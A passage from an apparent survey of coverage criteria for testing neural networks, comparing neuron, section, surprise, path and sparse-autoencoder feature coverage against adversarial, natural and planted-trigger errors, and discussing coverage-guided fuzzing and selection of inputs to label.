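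where λ sets how strongly training favours zeros. Each number in the list is a feature, and researchers hope that each will correspond to one recognisable thing. A coverage criterion could then require at least one test to activate each feature, which is neuron coverage with different units.

The idea of covering features predates its use with sparse autoencoders. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extracted hidden features from a network's activations and proposed two criteria, one for the features and one for the dependencies between them. It described this as a move from structural to semantic coverage.

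Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, come close to a criterion based on sparse autoencoders. Their feature activation coverage measures how varied a set of training texts for a language model is:

coverage = relevant features that the texts activate ÷ relevant features that a reference collection activates

Another language model classifies which features are relevant to the task. Suppose the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the new texts activate 150 of those and no others. Coverage is then 75%, and the method lists the 50 missing features with a description of each. A program uses each description to generate texts and keeps those that activate the missing feature. Advocates of interpretable criteria hope that uncovered items can be used in this way.

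The reference collection also helps with infeasible obligations, because it lists only features that at least one real text activates. The drawback is that a feature absent from the collection cannot appear as a gap. As printed, the formula can also exceed 100%, since the new texts might activate relevant features that the reference collection does not.

Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between this coverage and performance after training. With 2,000 generated examples, they matched a method that used 300,000. But these results are about choosing training data, and a varied training set can improve a model without being a good set of tests.

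Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose a coverage criterion based on directions in a language model's activations that they associate with safety concepts. It did better than neuron-level criteria in their own experiments. They choose the directions along which the activations for harmful prompts vary most, but this doesn't ensure that each direction matches a concept a person could name.

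No coverage criterion built on sparse autoencoder features appears to have been validated for finding faults. Existing criteria remain mostly structural, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). Recent work also gives reasons to doubt that the features are ready for this use.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features in image models with attributes that people had labelled. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was solid or striped, and checked whether the matching features responded. None of the existing measures they examined could reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. Longer lists of features matched the labels better but tended to respond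 less well to the targeted changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate length.

They also describe how one concept can split across several features. "Striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly would then cover both features, so the suite could reach full coverage without containing a striped belly, just as an ordinary face and a red car covered the clown's two neurons.

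The name a tester gives a feature can also be misleading. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples and compares it with the set of inputs that activate a feature. In its illustration, three features respond to tigers, but one also responds to cars. A tester who labelled that feature "tiger" could cover it with a photograph of a car. Combining features can narrow the set of inputs, but Zhang and colleagues prove that for some arrangements of examples, no finite combination of ReLU features separates a concept from everything else.

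Stability is also a problem. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. The paper studies autoencoders that are trained on the language model GPT-2 and keep only the *k* strongest features for each input. As both the total number of features and *k* increased, the rate fell from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare features and from 99.8% to 95.6% for common ones.

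Differences in coverage between test suites come mainly from rare features, because almost any suite will activate the common ones. In the largest autoencoder, rare features stopped being active after a paraphrase about 40% of the time. Some may respond to particular wording, in which case they should stop being active when it changes. A change to the training method raised the share of rare features that stayed active by 8.8 percentage points, but did not eliminate the problem.

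Infeasible obligations may return too. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) found that ordinary prompts activated over 99% of the features in several autoencoders for a model's first layer, but fewer in deeper layers. A tester cannot tell from the coverage score whether the remaining features are rare or dead, meaning that no input activates them.

### The price of an explanation

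Using explanations in a coverage criterion adds settings to choose. Neuron path coverage has four, and its activation-based version has five. A poor choice can discard the logic that the criterion should cover. On the digit network with one cluster per class, raising β, the threshold for keeping a neuron in an abstract path, from 0.6 to 0.9 shrank the abstract paths from 16.9% to 10.4% of the neurons. Masking the neurons outside these paths changed 2.3% of predictions when β was 0.6 and 59.8% when it was 0.9.

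Masking does let testers notice this and pick better settings. Neuron coverage has no comparable check for its threshold. But the best settings differed between networks, so a tester has to repeat the search for each network.

Path coverage also requires extracting a path for every training image, so testers need the training data, which outsiders may not have. Extracting 1,000 paths took between 2.6 and 59.7 seconds, depending on the network. At the slowest speed, a million images would take more than 16 hours. Developers can do this once per network but have to repeat it after retraining.

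Running time matters most when a program generates tests and recalculates coverage after each one. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* found that test generation guided by existing criteria spent over 80% of its time calculating coverage. A generator that doesn't compute the explanation can try more inputs in the same time.

A less visible drawback is that testers may examine only what the explanation selects. Importance-driven coverage uses the training data to select neurons, so it leaves out any neuron that is inactive on every training image, even one that is decisive when a strange object appears. Neuron path coverage is safer here because it calculates a new path for each test and can detect when that path is unusual. Neither criterion can correct an explanation method that misses an influential neuron. Developers who use the same method to design tests and diagnose failures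 would repeat its mistake.

### Who benefits from knowing the gaps

A criterion that finds fewer errors can be the better choice if the coverage gaps it reveals help people correct those errors. Suppose one criterion leads testers to 30 misclassified photographs with nothing obvious in common. Another leads them to only 20, but 15 of these belong to a poorly covered group, dogs in snow. Developers can then collect more photographs of dogs in snow, which might prevent hundreds of similar errors. The benefit disappears if the group is actually a mix of different images that someone has labelled "dogs in snow".

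The first criterion is better for an automatic test generator because it finds 30 errors instead of 20, and the generator doesn't use names. The same holds for a security team that only needs one working attack.

Safety assessors need to know what has not been tested as well as which failures were found. Coverage gaps with a clear meaning help them more than anyone else, but they also face the greatest risk if that meaning is wrong, because a high score based on a wrong explanation could persuade them to approve a poorly tested network. They should see evidence that the units are faithful and stable before any claim about what the units mean.

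Assessors can also find and name gaps in testing by using a written list of conditions, such as snow, darkness and heavy rain, without explaining the network. So an explanation-based criterion has to reveal something that such a list would miss. The cluster of 4s that look like 9s is a good candidate, because the people writing the list might not have thought of it.

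## Whether higher coverage goes with more errors found

A coverage score would help an assessor most if suites with higher scores also revealed more errors. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, call this idea the strong coverage hypothesis, a term from research on ordinary programs. The hypothesis is that a suite's coverage correlates at least moderately with the faults it detects. Evidence from ordinary programs supports it only weakly. For neural networks, the result depends on what researchers count as an error, and some criteria go from best to worst when that definition changes.

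### What counts as a fault

A wrong answer from a network can come from its training data, its design or the software that trained it, and often nobody finds out which. Researchers therefore count one of several substitutes for a fault:

| What researchers count | How they obtain it | Criteria it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | A program alters an image slightly to make the network change its answer | Those that react to unusual activations, such as surprise and boundary coverage |
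| Natural error | The network misclassifies an ordinary or slightly damaged photograph | Those that spread tests over many kinds of input |
| Seeded mutant | A tool damages the network or its training program, and the tests must expose the difference | Those that exercise many neurons, because the damage could be anywhere |
| Training mistake | Developers mislabel examples, leave some out or unknowingly include planted ones | Those that happen to register the affected inputs |

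Byun and colleagues complain that many papers do not specify whether they are testing for ordinary mistakes, such as confusing a mule with a donkey, or for mistakes caused by tampering, such as confusing a donkey with a cat in an altered photograph. They compare testing for these two different problems to functional testing and penetration testing (simulated break-ins), which software companies treat as separate jobs.

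When images have no labels, testers can use metamorphic testing. They alter an image in a way that should not affect the network's answer, such as by dimming it slightly, and count a failure if the answer changes. This finds inconsistent answers but misses errors where the network gives the same wrong answer both times.

### Suites of the same size

Early papers on network criteria often took a test set, added the same number of adversarial images and observed that coverage rose. Yan, Chen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, checked what happens if the added images are ordinary ones. They started with 5,000 digit images and measured section coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron:

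| Suite | Section coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 61.5% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 68.8% |

Ordinary images raised coverage more than adversarial ones did. Without the last row, the adversarial images would have appeared to cause an increase that mostly comes from having more tests. As with code, researchers need to compare suites of equal size to judge their quality. The survey by Guo and colleagues suggests that this is not yet routine. It lists nine studies in which researchers measured coverage while adding error-revealing inputs to a growing suite, and five in which they kept the size constant.

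### Errors and variety in suites of 800 inputs

Yan and colleagues then compared eight criteria on suites of 800 inputs, using ten pairs of networks and datasets. They built 500 suites for each combination of network and method of making adversarial examples. Errors made up 0% to 70% of each suite, and every suite for a classifier included every class. They measured how coverage related to the share of errors with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

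In a second experiment, they fixed the share of errors at 50% and varied the number of classes in the suite from a tenth of them to all. In a third, they repeated the first experiment with suites drawn from only a tenth of the classes, which for handwritten digits means one of the ten digits.

The table gives the median correlation over six image classifiers and four attacks, 24 results in all.

| Criterion | Share of errors, all classes present | Number of classes | Share of errors, a tenth of the classes |
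|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (threshold 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Top-10 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 1,000-multisection | −0.84 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Importance-driven | −0.10 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Boundary | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Strong activation | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 0.91 | −0.23 | 0.83 |
| Surprise, distance-based | 0.92 | −0.18 | 0.92 |

Surprise coverage tracks errors and ignores variety, while neuron and top-10 coverage do the opposite when all classes are present. (The correlations for the number of classes are a little flattering. Yan and colleagues calculated them from typical coverage at ten levels of variety, so any steady rise gives a value close to 1.)

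Yan and colleagues explain the results for activation-based criteria by the fact that different neurons respond to different classes. If a suite contains only 3s and the network mistakes some of them for 8s, those images probably activate neurons that usually respond to 8s, which raises coverage. In a suite with all ten digits, real 8s have already activated those neurons, so the misclassified 3s don't raise coverage.

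Section coverage falls as errors increase. According to Yan and colleagues, this happens because erroneous inputs tend to push neurons towards the ends of their ranges. More tests then reach the same few sections, leaving those in the middle uncovered.

The correlations differed greatly between networks, which the medians don't show. On VGG-16, a network for small colour photographs, distance-based surprise had correlations of 0.92 to 0.95 with errors, compared with only 0.18 to 0.58 for the likelihood-based version. On a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, the distance-based version was negatively correlated with errors (−0.26 to −0.60), and the likelihood-based version did better, at 0.51 to 0.81. Which version of surprise coverage a tester should use therefore depends on the network.

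The correlation also depends on the attack. On the network AlexNet, boundary coverage had a correlation of 0.80 with errors under the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in one step, and −0.34 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Yan and colleagues think the one-step method's images are so unlike natural ones that they may be irrelevant to the task. Such images easily push neurons above the highest values they reached in training.

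For two networks that steer cars, the correlations were often stronger, but no more consistent. When the experimenters changed the lighting in road images, neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.76 with errors on one network and 0.80 on the other, although both are versions of the same design. Section coverage, which had a strong negative correlation with errors for the classifiers, had correlations of 0.81 and 0.88 on the first network.

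Yan and colleagues left the MC/DC-style criteria out of the main study because they are slow to compute on large networks. In a smaller trial with 200 suites of 1,000 images, sign-sign coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with errors.

### Errors or signs of tampering?

The experiment behind the strong result for surprise coverage has a weakness. Well-trained networks make few mistakes on ordinary images, so Yan and colleagues added adversarial examples to get more errors. The correctly classified images were all natural, so a test suite with more errors usually had more altered images too. A criterion that only detected whether images had been altered would have scored just as well.

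An earlier version of the study, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), used a partly different set of networks and also built suites of natural images alone. (This is not the Chen who studied Java test suites.) On the digit classifier, the correlation between likelihood-based surprise and errors was at least 0.91 when the suites included adversarial images, and 0.12 when they did not. Across nine networks and seven criteria, every correlation for suites of natural images alone was between −0.21 and 0.20.

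Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of natural errors, which leaves the suites too alike for a correlation to show. That is plausible for the digits, where accuracy was 98.7% and a random suite of 1,000 images would contain about 13 errors, give or take three or four. But one of the ImageNet classifiers got more than a third of its images wrong. Random suites of 1,000 of those images would contain about 353 errors, give or take 15, so nearly all of them would have an error rate between 32% and 38%. These suites were alike because they were chosen at random. The experimenters had enough natural errors to build some suites with 10% errors and others with 60%.

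The experiment removes most of the reason to think that surprise coverage tracks natural errors, but it does not establish that coverage is unrelated to them. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of natural errors, neuron path coverage rose with it in most cases.

According to Guo and colleagues, Li and others reported in 2019 that coverage based on neuron outputs had no significant correlation with misclassification rates on natural inputs. They attributed the apparent effectiveness of high-coverage suites to the adversarial search that produced the tests. Their study was preliminary and used two datasets. By contrast, Wang and others found in 2024 that surprise was better than neuron outputs at detecting errors on inputs that resemble the training data. However, they used the criteria to decide which tests to run first, and a measure can rank individual tests well without giving a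 useful score to a whole suite.

Surprise coverage also depends on its upper bound, U. Both versions of the study by Yan, Chen and their colleagues set U to the highest surprise of any test input, so no input was excluded. Chen and colleagues then lowered U to exclude the most surprising 10%. The table shows the correlation between likelihood-based surprise coverage and the share of Carlini–Wagner images in the suite.

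| Network | U at the maximum | U lowered |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 0.91 | −0.21 |
| ResNet-20, small colour photographs | 0.68 | −0.86 |

A likely explanation is that ordinary images fall mostly in the lower buckets and adversarial images in the higher ones. With U at the maximum, replacing an ordinary image with an adversarial one often fills a new bucket. If U is lower, many adversarial images don't count toward coverage, so the swap only removes a test that did. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on setting U, so a tester who uses it as intended, to exclude irrelevant inputs, could get the opposite ranking of test suites.

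### Poisoned training data and mutants

A mistake planted in the training data is closer to a fault in a program than an adversarial image is, because the experimenter knows what caused the mistake, while an adversarial image exposes a weakness that almost every network has. Usman and colleagues added a small white square to the corner of 600 of the 60,000 digit images in a training set, so that the network learned to answer "7" whenever the square appeared. The network correctly classified 98.6% of clean test images but only 10.4% of those with the square, about the share of digits that are 7s.

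They then took suites of 1,000 clean images and replaced up to 10% of the images in each suite with ones that had the square. They tested 14 settings of the structural criteria this way, then repeated the test with adversarial images. A separate comparison used suites of 800 images, each containing one to ten different digits.

| What increased in the suite | Settings for which coverage rose, out of 14 |
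|---|---|
| Number of different digits | 11 |
| Adversarial images | 10 |
| Images with the planted square | 5 |

For the planted square, the five were boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, both versions of section coverage and one version of top-*k* coverage. Four settings fell, including neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, and the rest hardly changed. Among the rest, neuron coverage at a threshold of zero could not rise because it was already at 100%, and sign-sign coverage stayed at 0%.

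Usman and colleagues rescaled their graphs as Xie and colleagues did, which hides how large each rise was. Their counts of how many tests met each obligation are more informative. In the clean suites, no more than one test met any strong-activation obligation. With 100 poisoned images in the suite, about 65 tests met the same one. Coverage barely changes, because it counts an obligation once however many tests meet it, but a developer looking at the counts would see that something odd was driving one neuron far beyond its usual range.

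Section coverage rose with adversarial images in Usman and colleagues' experiment, whereas Yan and colleagues found correlations of −0.85 to −0.97 on digits. Both experiments included images from the one-step attack. The difference may come from the networks, the strength of the attack or the proportion of adversarial images, which Usman and colleagues never raised above a tenth of the suite. A few adversarial images can reach new sections near the ends of the ranges, but when they make up half the suite, they displace the ordinary images that covered the middle.

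Mutants are even more like faults in code. Jahangirova and others compared coverage with mutation scores. Guo and colleagues class that comparison among those that add inputs to a suite, which tends to raise both coverage and the mutation score whether or not the two are related. Mutants can also be too easy to kill. In the experiment by Dola and colleagues, the left-leaning digits killed every mutant.

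### Failures on new data

Byun and colleagues studied how criteria perform on new data not crafted by an attacker. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: reading digits, classifying small colour photographs and steering a car. For the first two tasks, they assembled a pool of about 90,000 images from newer collections and from versions degraded by effects such as noise. For steering, they used 55,262 road images recorded under different conditions from the training data.

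For each criterion, a program went through the pool in the same random order and kept each image that raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. The table gives the failures found as a share of 10,000, with the range across three networks.

| Task | Random choice | Distance-based surprise | Manifold combination | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.0% to 11.5% | 20.7% to 26.6% | 7.1% to 7.7% | 1.4% to 6.3% |
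| Colour photographs | 11.2% to 11.4% | 10.9% to 17.8% | 11.2% to 11.6% | 0.5% to 3.9% |
| Steering | 16.0% to 17.4% | Not applicable | 40.0% to 65.0% | 15.5% to 35.4% |

(The random figure for one colour network is 1.1% in the paper, which looks like a misprint for 11.1%, so the table omits it.)

Distance-based surprise found about twice as many failures as random choice on digits, but did no better than random choice on one of the colour networks. On steering, manifold combination coverage, which is computed only from the inputs, found far more failures than the other criteria. Byun and colleagues suggest that criteria that reward novelty do well there because the test roads are very different from the training roads.

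The low figures can mislead because they appear to be shares of the full 10,000 tests, even though several criteria stopped early when no remaining image raised coverage. Byun and colleagues report that neuron coverage found failures very efficiently at first but then had no obligations left to meet. Per test, most criteria did slightly better than random choice, but the purely structural ones were not meaningfully better on digits or photographs.

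They also scored each suite on balance, meaning how closely its mix of labels matched the training data, with 1 for a perfect match. Randomly chosen suites of road images scored 0.64, because the pool was lopsided. Suites chosen by manifold combination coverage scored about 0.80, so for steering this criterion both found more failures and improved balance. Surprise coverage found the most failures on digits, but it made two of the three suites less balanced than random choice did.

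### Robustness and fairness

Dong and others compared coverage with a network's robustness, its ability to keep giving the right answer when the input changes a little. According to Yan and colleagues, they found very limited correlation. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it sounds, because coverage depends on the test suite as well as the network. Adding tests can raise coverage from 50% to 90% without changing the network's weights or its robustness.

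Guo and colleagues list only two papers, among the 89 in their survey, that relate coverage to a network's fairness across groups of people. One of them also compares coverage before and after developers reduce a bias. A test suite could activate every neuron using photographs of only one group, which would not show how the network treats anyone else. To detect unfairness, testers need to know which group each input represents, and none of the neuron-based criteria includes that information.

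### Where the rankings reverse

The table brings the comparisons together. It covers only suites of equal size, or suites built under the same limit.

| What the experimenters measured | Highest or rising coverage | Near zero, falling or lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, mostly adversarial, all classes present | Surprise | Section coverage (strongly negative) |
| The same, from a tenth of the classes | Surprise, top-10, neuron | Boundary, strong activation |
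| Natural errors in random suites | None | All seven criteria tested |
| Images with a planted trigger | Section, boundary, strong activation | Neuron, most MC/DC-style criteria |
| Failures on new digits | Distance-based surprise | Neuron, boundary |
| Failures on new roads | Manifold combination | Neuron |
| Number of classes | Neuron, top-10 | Surprise |

Section coverage ranks last for adversarial errors in the large study but is among the best for planted triggers. Surprise coverage ranks first for adversarial errors and last for variety. Only neuron, section and boundary coverage were included in all seven comparisons, and the networks and settings varied, so differences between the studies may explain part of the pattern. But the contrast between errors and variety comes from one team, which used the same six classifiers and suite size for both.

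### What defenders of coverage reply

One reply is that the early criteria were crude. For example, Byun and colleagues point out that the sigmoid activation function always returns a positive number, so with a threshold of zero a single image can cover nearly every neuron that uses it. An equally good network with a different activation function would get a much lower coverage score. Newer criteria avoid this problem, but they don't necessarily correlate with errors. Importance-driven coverage, the most recent criterion in the study by Yan and colleagues, had a median correlation of −0.10 with errors. Neuron path coverage still needs an independent test.

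Another reply is that adversarial inputs are a poor way to judge coverage criteria, because most users never meet an attacker. This is a fair criticism of the negative results for neuron coverage, but it applies equally to the best result for surprise coverage, which also depends on adversarial inputs.

The most interesting reply is that coverage was never supposed to measure the share of failing tests. In ordinary software, researchers count how many different faults a suite detects. In most of these network studies, they count how many of its inputs fail, and those can all have the same cause. The small network that outputs A whenever x1 is larger, and misses the rule about sums above 10, makes the difference clear:

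| Suite | Tests that fail | Neuron coverage | 4-multisection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5), (9, 6), (7, 4), (10, 7) | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| (1, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3) | 0% | 100% | 75% |

All four tests in the failing suite find the same fault, so three are redundant and the suite's low score on both criteria is correct. Across many suites like these, coverage and the share of failures would be negatively correlated even if the criteria measured variety perfectly. Kim and colleagues made a similar point when they defended other criteria against NeuraL Coverage.

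However, the second suite finds no errors, and the argument does not show that its high score is useful. If coverage measures variety, its defenders have to show that this kind of variety eventually exposes more distinct faults. The evidence from Yan and colleagues concerns the number of classes, which a tester can count directly from the labels, or from the network's predictions if there are no labels. Neuron coverage would be worth computing if it measured differences within a class, such as unusual ways of writing a 4. Yan and colleagues also call for finer measures of variety.

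### What a fair benchmark would need

Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate coverage criteria, and call for standard guidelines on experiments and datasets. Their survey includes papers up to April 2025, and there appears to be no benchmark designed to settle the question. The collection of handwritten digits used in 64 of the 89 papers is a poor substitute, because modern networks make very few natural errors on it.

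A fair benchmark would need faults with known causes. Experimenters could plant them by training networks with one group of images missing, another mislabelled and a third carrying a trigger. They would then score each test suite by how many different faults it exposes. Of two 800-image suites, one that reveals 12 of 20 faults would beat one that reveals five, even if the second has more failing images. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the benchmark should also include natural errors that people have grouped by cause.

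The test suites would need to be the same size and cover the same range of difficulty, with the mix of classes held constant in some comparisons and varied in others. Both the correctly answered tests and the failures should include altered images, because otherwise a criterion could succeed by detecting the alteration. Each criterion's settings would have to be fixed before anyone saw the results, given how changing U affected surprise coverage.

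Researchers should also compare every criterion with simple alternatives, such as choosing images at random, counting classes, or picking the images about which the network is least certain. In the experiment by Byun and colleagues, picking the least certain images filled 41% of the budget with failures on one digit-recognition network, compared with 20.7% for the best coverage criterion used alone.

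## Whether the best criterion depends on the task

Developers also use coverage while building a test suite. It can guide a program that generates tests, or help decide which unlabelled photographs to label first. Regulators, meanwhile, need rules for judging whether developers have tested enough. A criterion that ranks finished suites poorly could still do one of these jobs well.

### How coverage steers a test generator

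Fuzzing means running software on large numbers of automatically altered inputs to see what fails. In coverage-guided fuzzing, a coverage criterion decides which altered inputs are worth altering further. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, describe the loop for image classifiers:

1. Put test images that the network classifies correctly into a queue.
2. Take an image from the queue and alter it, for example by adding fog, rain or blur.
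3. If the network now gives a wrong answer, save the altered image as a failure.
4. If the answer is still right but the image raises coverage, add it to the queue. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty or the fuzzer reaches a set number of rounds.

*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares fuzzing neural networks to fuzzing ordinary programs. A fuzzer for networks keeps an input that activates a new neuron, much as a fuzzer for code keeps an input that makes the program jump between two pieces of code in a new way.

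The fuzzer checks every answer, so the criterion is needed only to select which correctly classified inputs to keep, and it can discard ones that lead towards failures. For example, the small network answers A whenever x1 is larger than x2, although the correct answer is B when x1 + x2 exceeds 10. Suppose a fuzzer starts from (3, 0), can change x1 and x2 by at most 2 each per round, and uses neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5. It could expose the fault in two rounds by going from (3, 0) to (5, 2) and then to (7, 4). But (5, 2) produces the same activations as (3, 0), so the fuzzer discards it. The only other input it will ever keep is one that activates h2, such as (1, 2), and no single change takes that input's sum above 10. A fuzzer that kept every altered input could find the fault.

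### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage makes generated tests better. They started with two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD alters an image in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the network's error most, and limits how far any pixel can change. To both attacks they added a second goal, which was to make the activations within a layer more even:

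penalty = λ × (unevenness of the activations in the chosen layer)

Evening out the activations tends to activate inactive neurons, and λ sets how much weight this gets relative to fooling the network. At a threshold of 0.2, neuron coverage was on average 17% higher than on the original images.

One study generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images for eight networks and measured how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite. It computed 64 correlations for each quality and counted those of at least 0.7 as strong.

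| Quality | What they measured | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Share of images the network got wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | Two standard scores for realistic images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output balance | How evenly the predictions spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, but their data don't support a claim that strong. Averaged over the networks, seven of the eight correlations with defects were between −0.08 and 0.10, so there was no consistent relationship in either direction. Later in the paper, they claim only a lack of correlation, not causation.

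The attacks' success rate did fall as λ rose, from 65% without the penalty to 35% at its highest weight. But any additional goal could lower the success rate, because the same small changes to the pixels have to serve both that goal and the attack. The study did not include a control with an irrelevant goal, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to coverage.

Another of their experiments gives a clearer reason for caution. They took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage, which increased by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. Images of 8s activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the alterations could raise coverage by making other digits look like 8s to the network.

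Neuron coverage also favors images that combine many features. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single photograph with both covers both neurons, so generating an image of a stop sign on an empty road would not increase coverage.

### Coverage guidance compared with gradients

A fuzzer guided by coverage tries alterations and observes what happens. A gradient-based attack instead calculates which change to the image will increase the error. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared the two approaches on eight networks, with 1,000 images per method for each network. (This is not the Yan who led the study of 800-input suites.)

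PGD fooled seven of the networks on at least 99.8% of its images, while the coverage-guided fuzzer DeepHunter fooled those seven on 61.7% to 94.4% of its own. DeepHunter did better only on VGG-16, a classifier of small colour photographs, at 94.4% compared with PGD's 88.7%. DeepHunter also changed individual pixels 3 to 100 times as much as PGD did. That comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, because rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels a lot without changing what it shows. Yan and colleagues concede that a better measure is needed.

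They also ran gradient-based attacks designed to limit any increase in coverage, and these still succeeded almost every time. An input can therefore expose an error without adding much coverage, so coverage may not guide a fuzzer towards it.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more networks, a set of satellite images and a one-step gradient attack that needs less computation. The gradient methods again caused significantly more errors. Yang and colleagues suspected that DeepHunter's rotations and blurring might be making it less effective, so they also tested one version limited to these alterations and another limited to changes such as brightness and noise. The two versions did not differ significantly.

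These results favour gradients when the goal is to find as many errors as possible through tiny changes. But DeepHunter and PGD differ in how they alter images as well as in what guides them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage. Researchers need to run the same fuzzer with and without coverage guidance to measure that effect.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) includes such a control for systems that combine a neural network with logical reasoning. The guided and random searches used the same starting inputs, alterations and number of queries. The guided search did better in all nine combinations of dataset and model, in one case by 12.68% to 1.13%. However, the guidance combined five signals, including closeness to a decision boundary, uncertainty and novelty, so the result supports using feedback but not any particular coverage criterion.

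### Repairing the network with generated tests

Developers can add generated failures to the training data and retrain the network, which is the closest equivalent to fixing a bug. Yan and colleagues found that this mostly helps against the kind of alteration used in retraining. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three networks that read house numbers.

| Retrained with | On DeepHunter's images | On PGD's images |
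|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | +5.1 to +6.9 | 0 to +1.1 |
| PGD images | −5.2 to −4.8 | +44.6 to +50.6 |

Yang and colleagues tested more directly whether coverage matters for retraining. They used DeepHunter's alterations to produce misclassified images and divided the images by whether they activated new neurons. They then retrained networks on each group and compared them on 11 measures of quality, such as the error rate on adversarial images. None of the differences was statistically significant. Since all the images came from the same generator, this is better evidence about coverage than the comparison with PGD. It doesn't prove that the groups are equally useful, because the smallest *p*-values were 0.079 and a larger experiment might find a difference.

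### A comparison of seven criteria in one fuzzer

Vekariya and colleagues ran the same fuzzer in 84 set-ups, combining seven criteria, three ways of choosing images from the queue and four datasets. The criteria were neuron, section and boundary coverage, three kinds of surprise, and latent space class dispersion, which is the average distance between the tests' activations in the final layer and the centre of their class in the training data.

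The table shows five of the criteria. Times are averages over the four datasets, and coverage is for the failures generated from small photographs in 100 classes.

| Criterion that guided the fuzzer | Time | Neuron coverage | Section coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 18.6 hours | 63.1% | 74.9% | 52.2% |
| Section | 52.5 hours | 63.7% | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| Surprise, likelihood-based | 2.5 hours | 65.6% | 78.9% | 52.0% |
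| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 2.5 hours | 62.4% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Class dispersion | 2.1 hours | 66.2% | 79.8% | 53.2% |

Using class dispersion as a guide raised neuron coverage more than using neuron coverage itself on all four datasets, and took about a ninth of the time. Larger sets of failures could explain part of the difference in coverage, since more images tend to cover more neurons.

The choice of criterion had only a modest effect on repair by retraining, which raised average accuracy on generated failures from 2.8% to 80.4%. The share of original images that led to a failure ranged from 7.0% to 77.6% depending on how images were chosen from the queue, but differed negligibly between criteria. All 84 set-ups used coverage guidance, so the experiment can't show how much any criterion contributed.

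Class dispersion would be a poor criterion for grading a suite. If one test is at a distance of 4 from its class centre, adding another at a distance of 2 lowers the average to 3, so the score is not monotonic. It also has no upper limit, and reached 193 on traffic signs. Neither problem affects the fuzzer, which only checks whether an altered image is further from the centre than the image it came from. With the surprise criteria, the fuzzer likewise keeps an image that is more surprising than its parent, whether or not it fills a new bucket. A criterion can therefore be good for generating tests without having the formal properties needed to grade a suite.

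The fast criteria save time in test generation but have no clear advantage in the errors they help to repair. A developer who can calculate gradients and cares about tiny changes should start with an attack such as PGD. Fuzzing is more useful for fog, rotation and other changes that such attacks do not cover.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A company may have a million unlabelled road photographs and enough money to label 5,000. It wants to label the ones its network gets wrong. It can use a coverage criterion to choose them, by repeatedly picking the photograph that adds most to coverage. Guo and colleagues describe this as one of the main uses of coverage, because labels are expensive.

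A simpler approach is to pick the photographs about which the network is least certain. DeepGini, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2020, calculates uncertainty from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes:

DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability for class *i*. If someone drew two classes at random according to these probabilities, DeepGini would be the chance that they differed. An even simpler score is 1 minus the highest probability. The scores often agree but can rank inputs differently:

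| Probabilities for three classes | DeepGini | 1 − highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

DeepGini ranks the input in the bottom row first for labelling, while the simpler score ranks the one in the middle row first.

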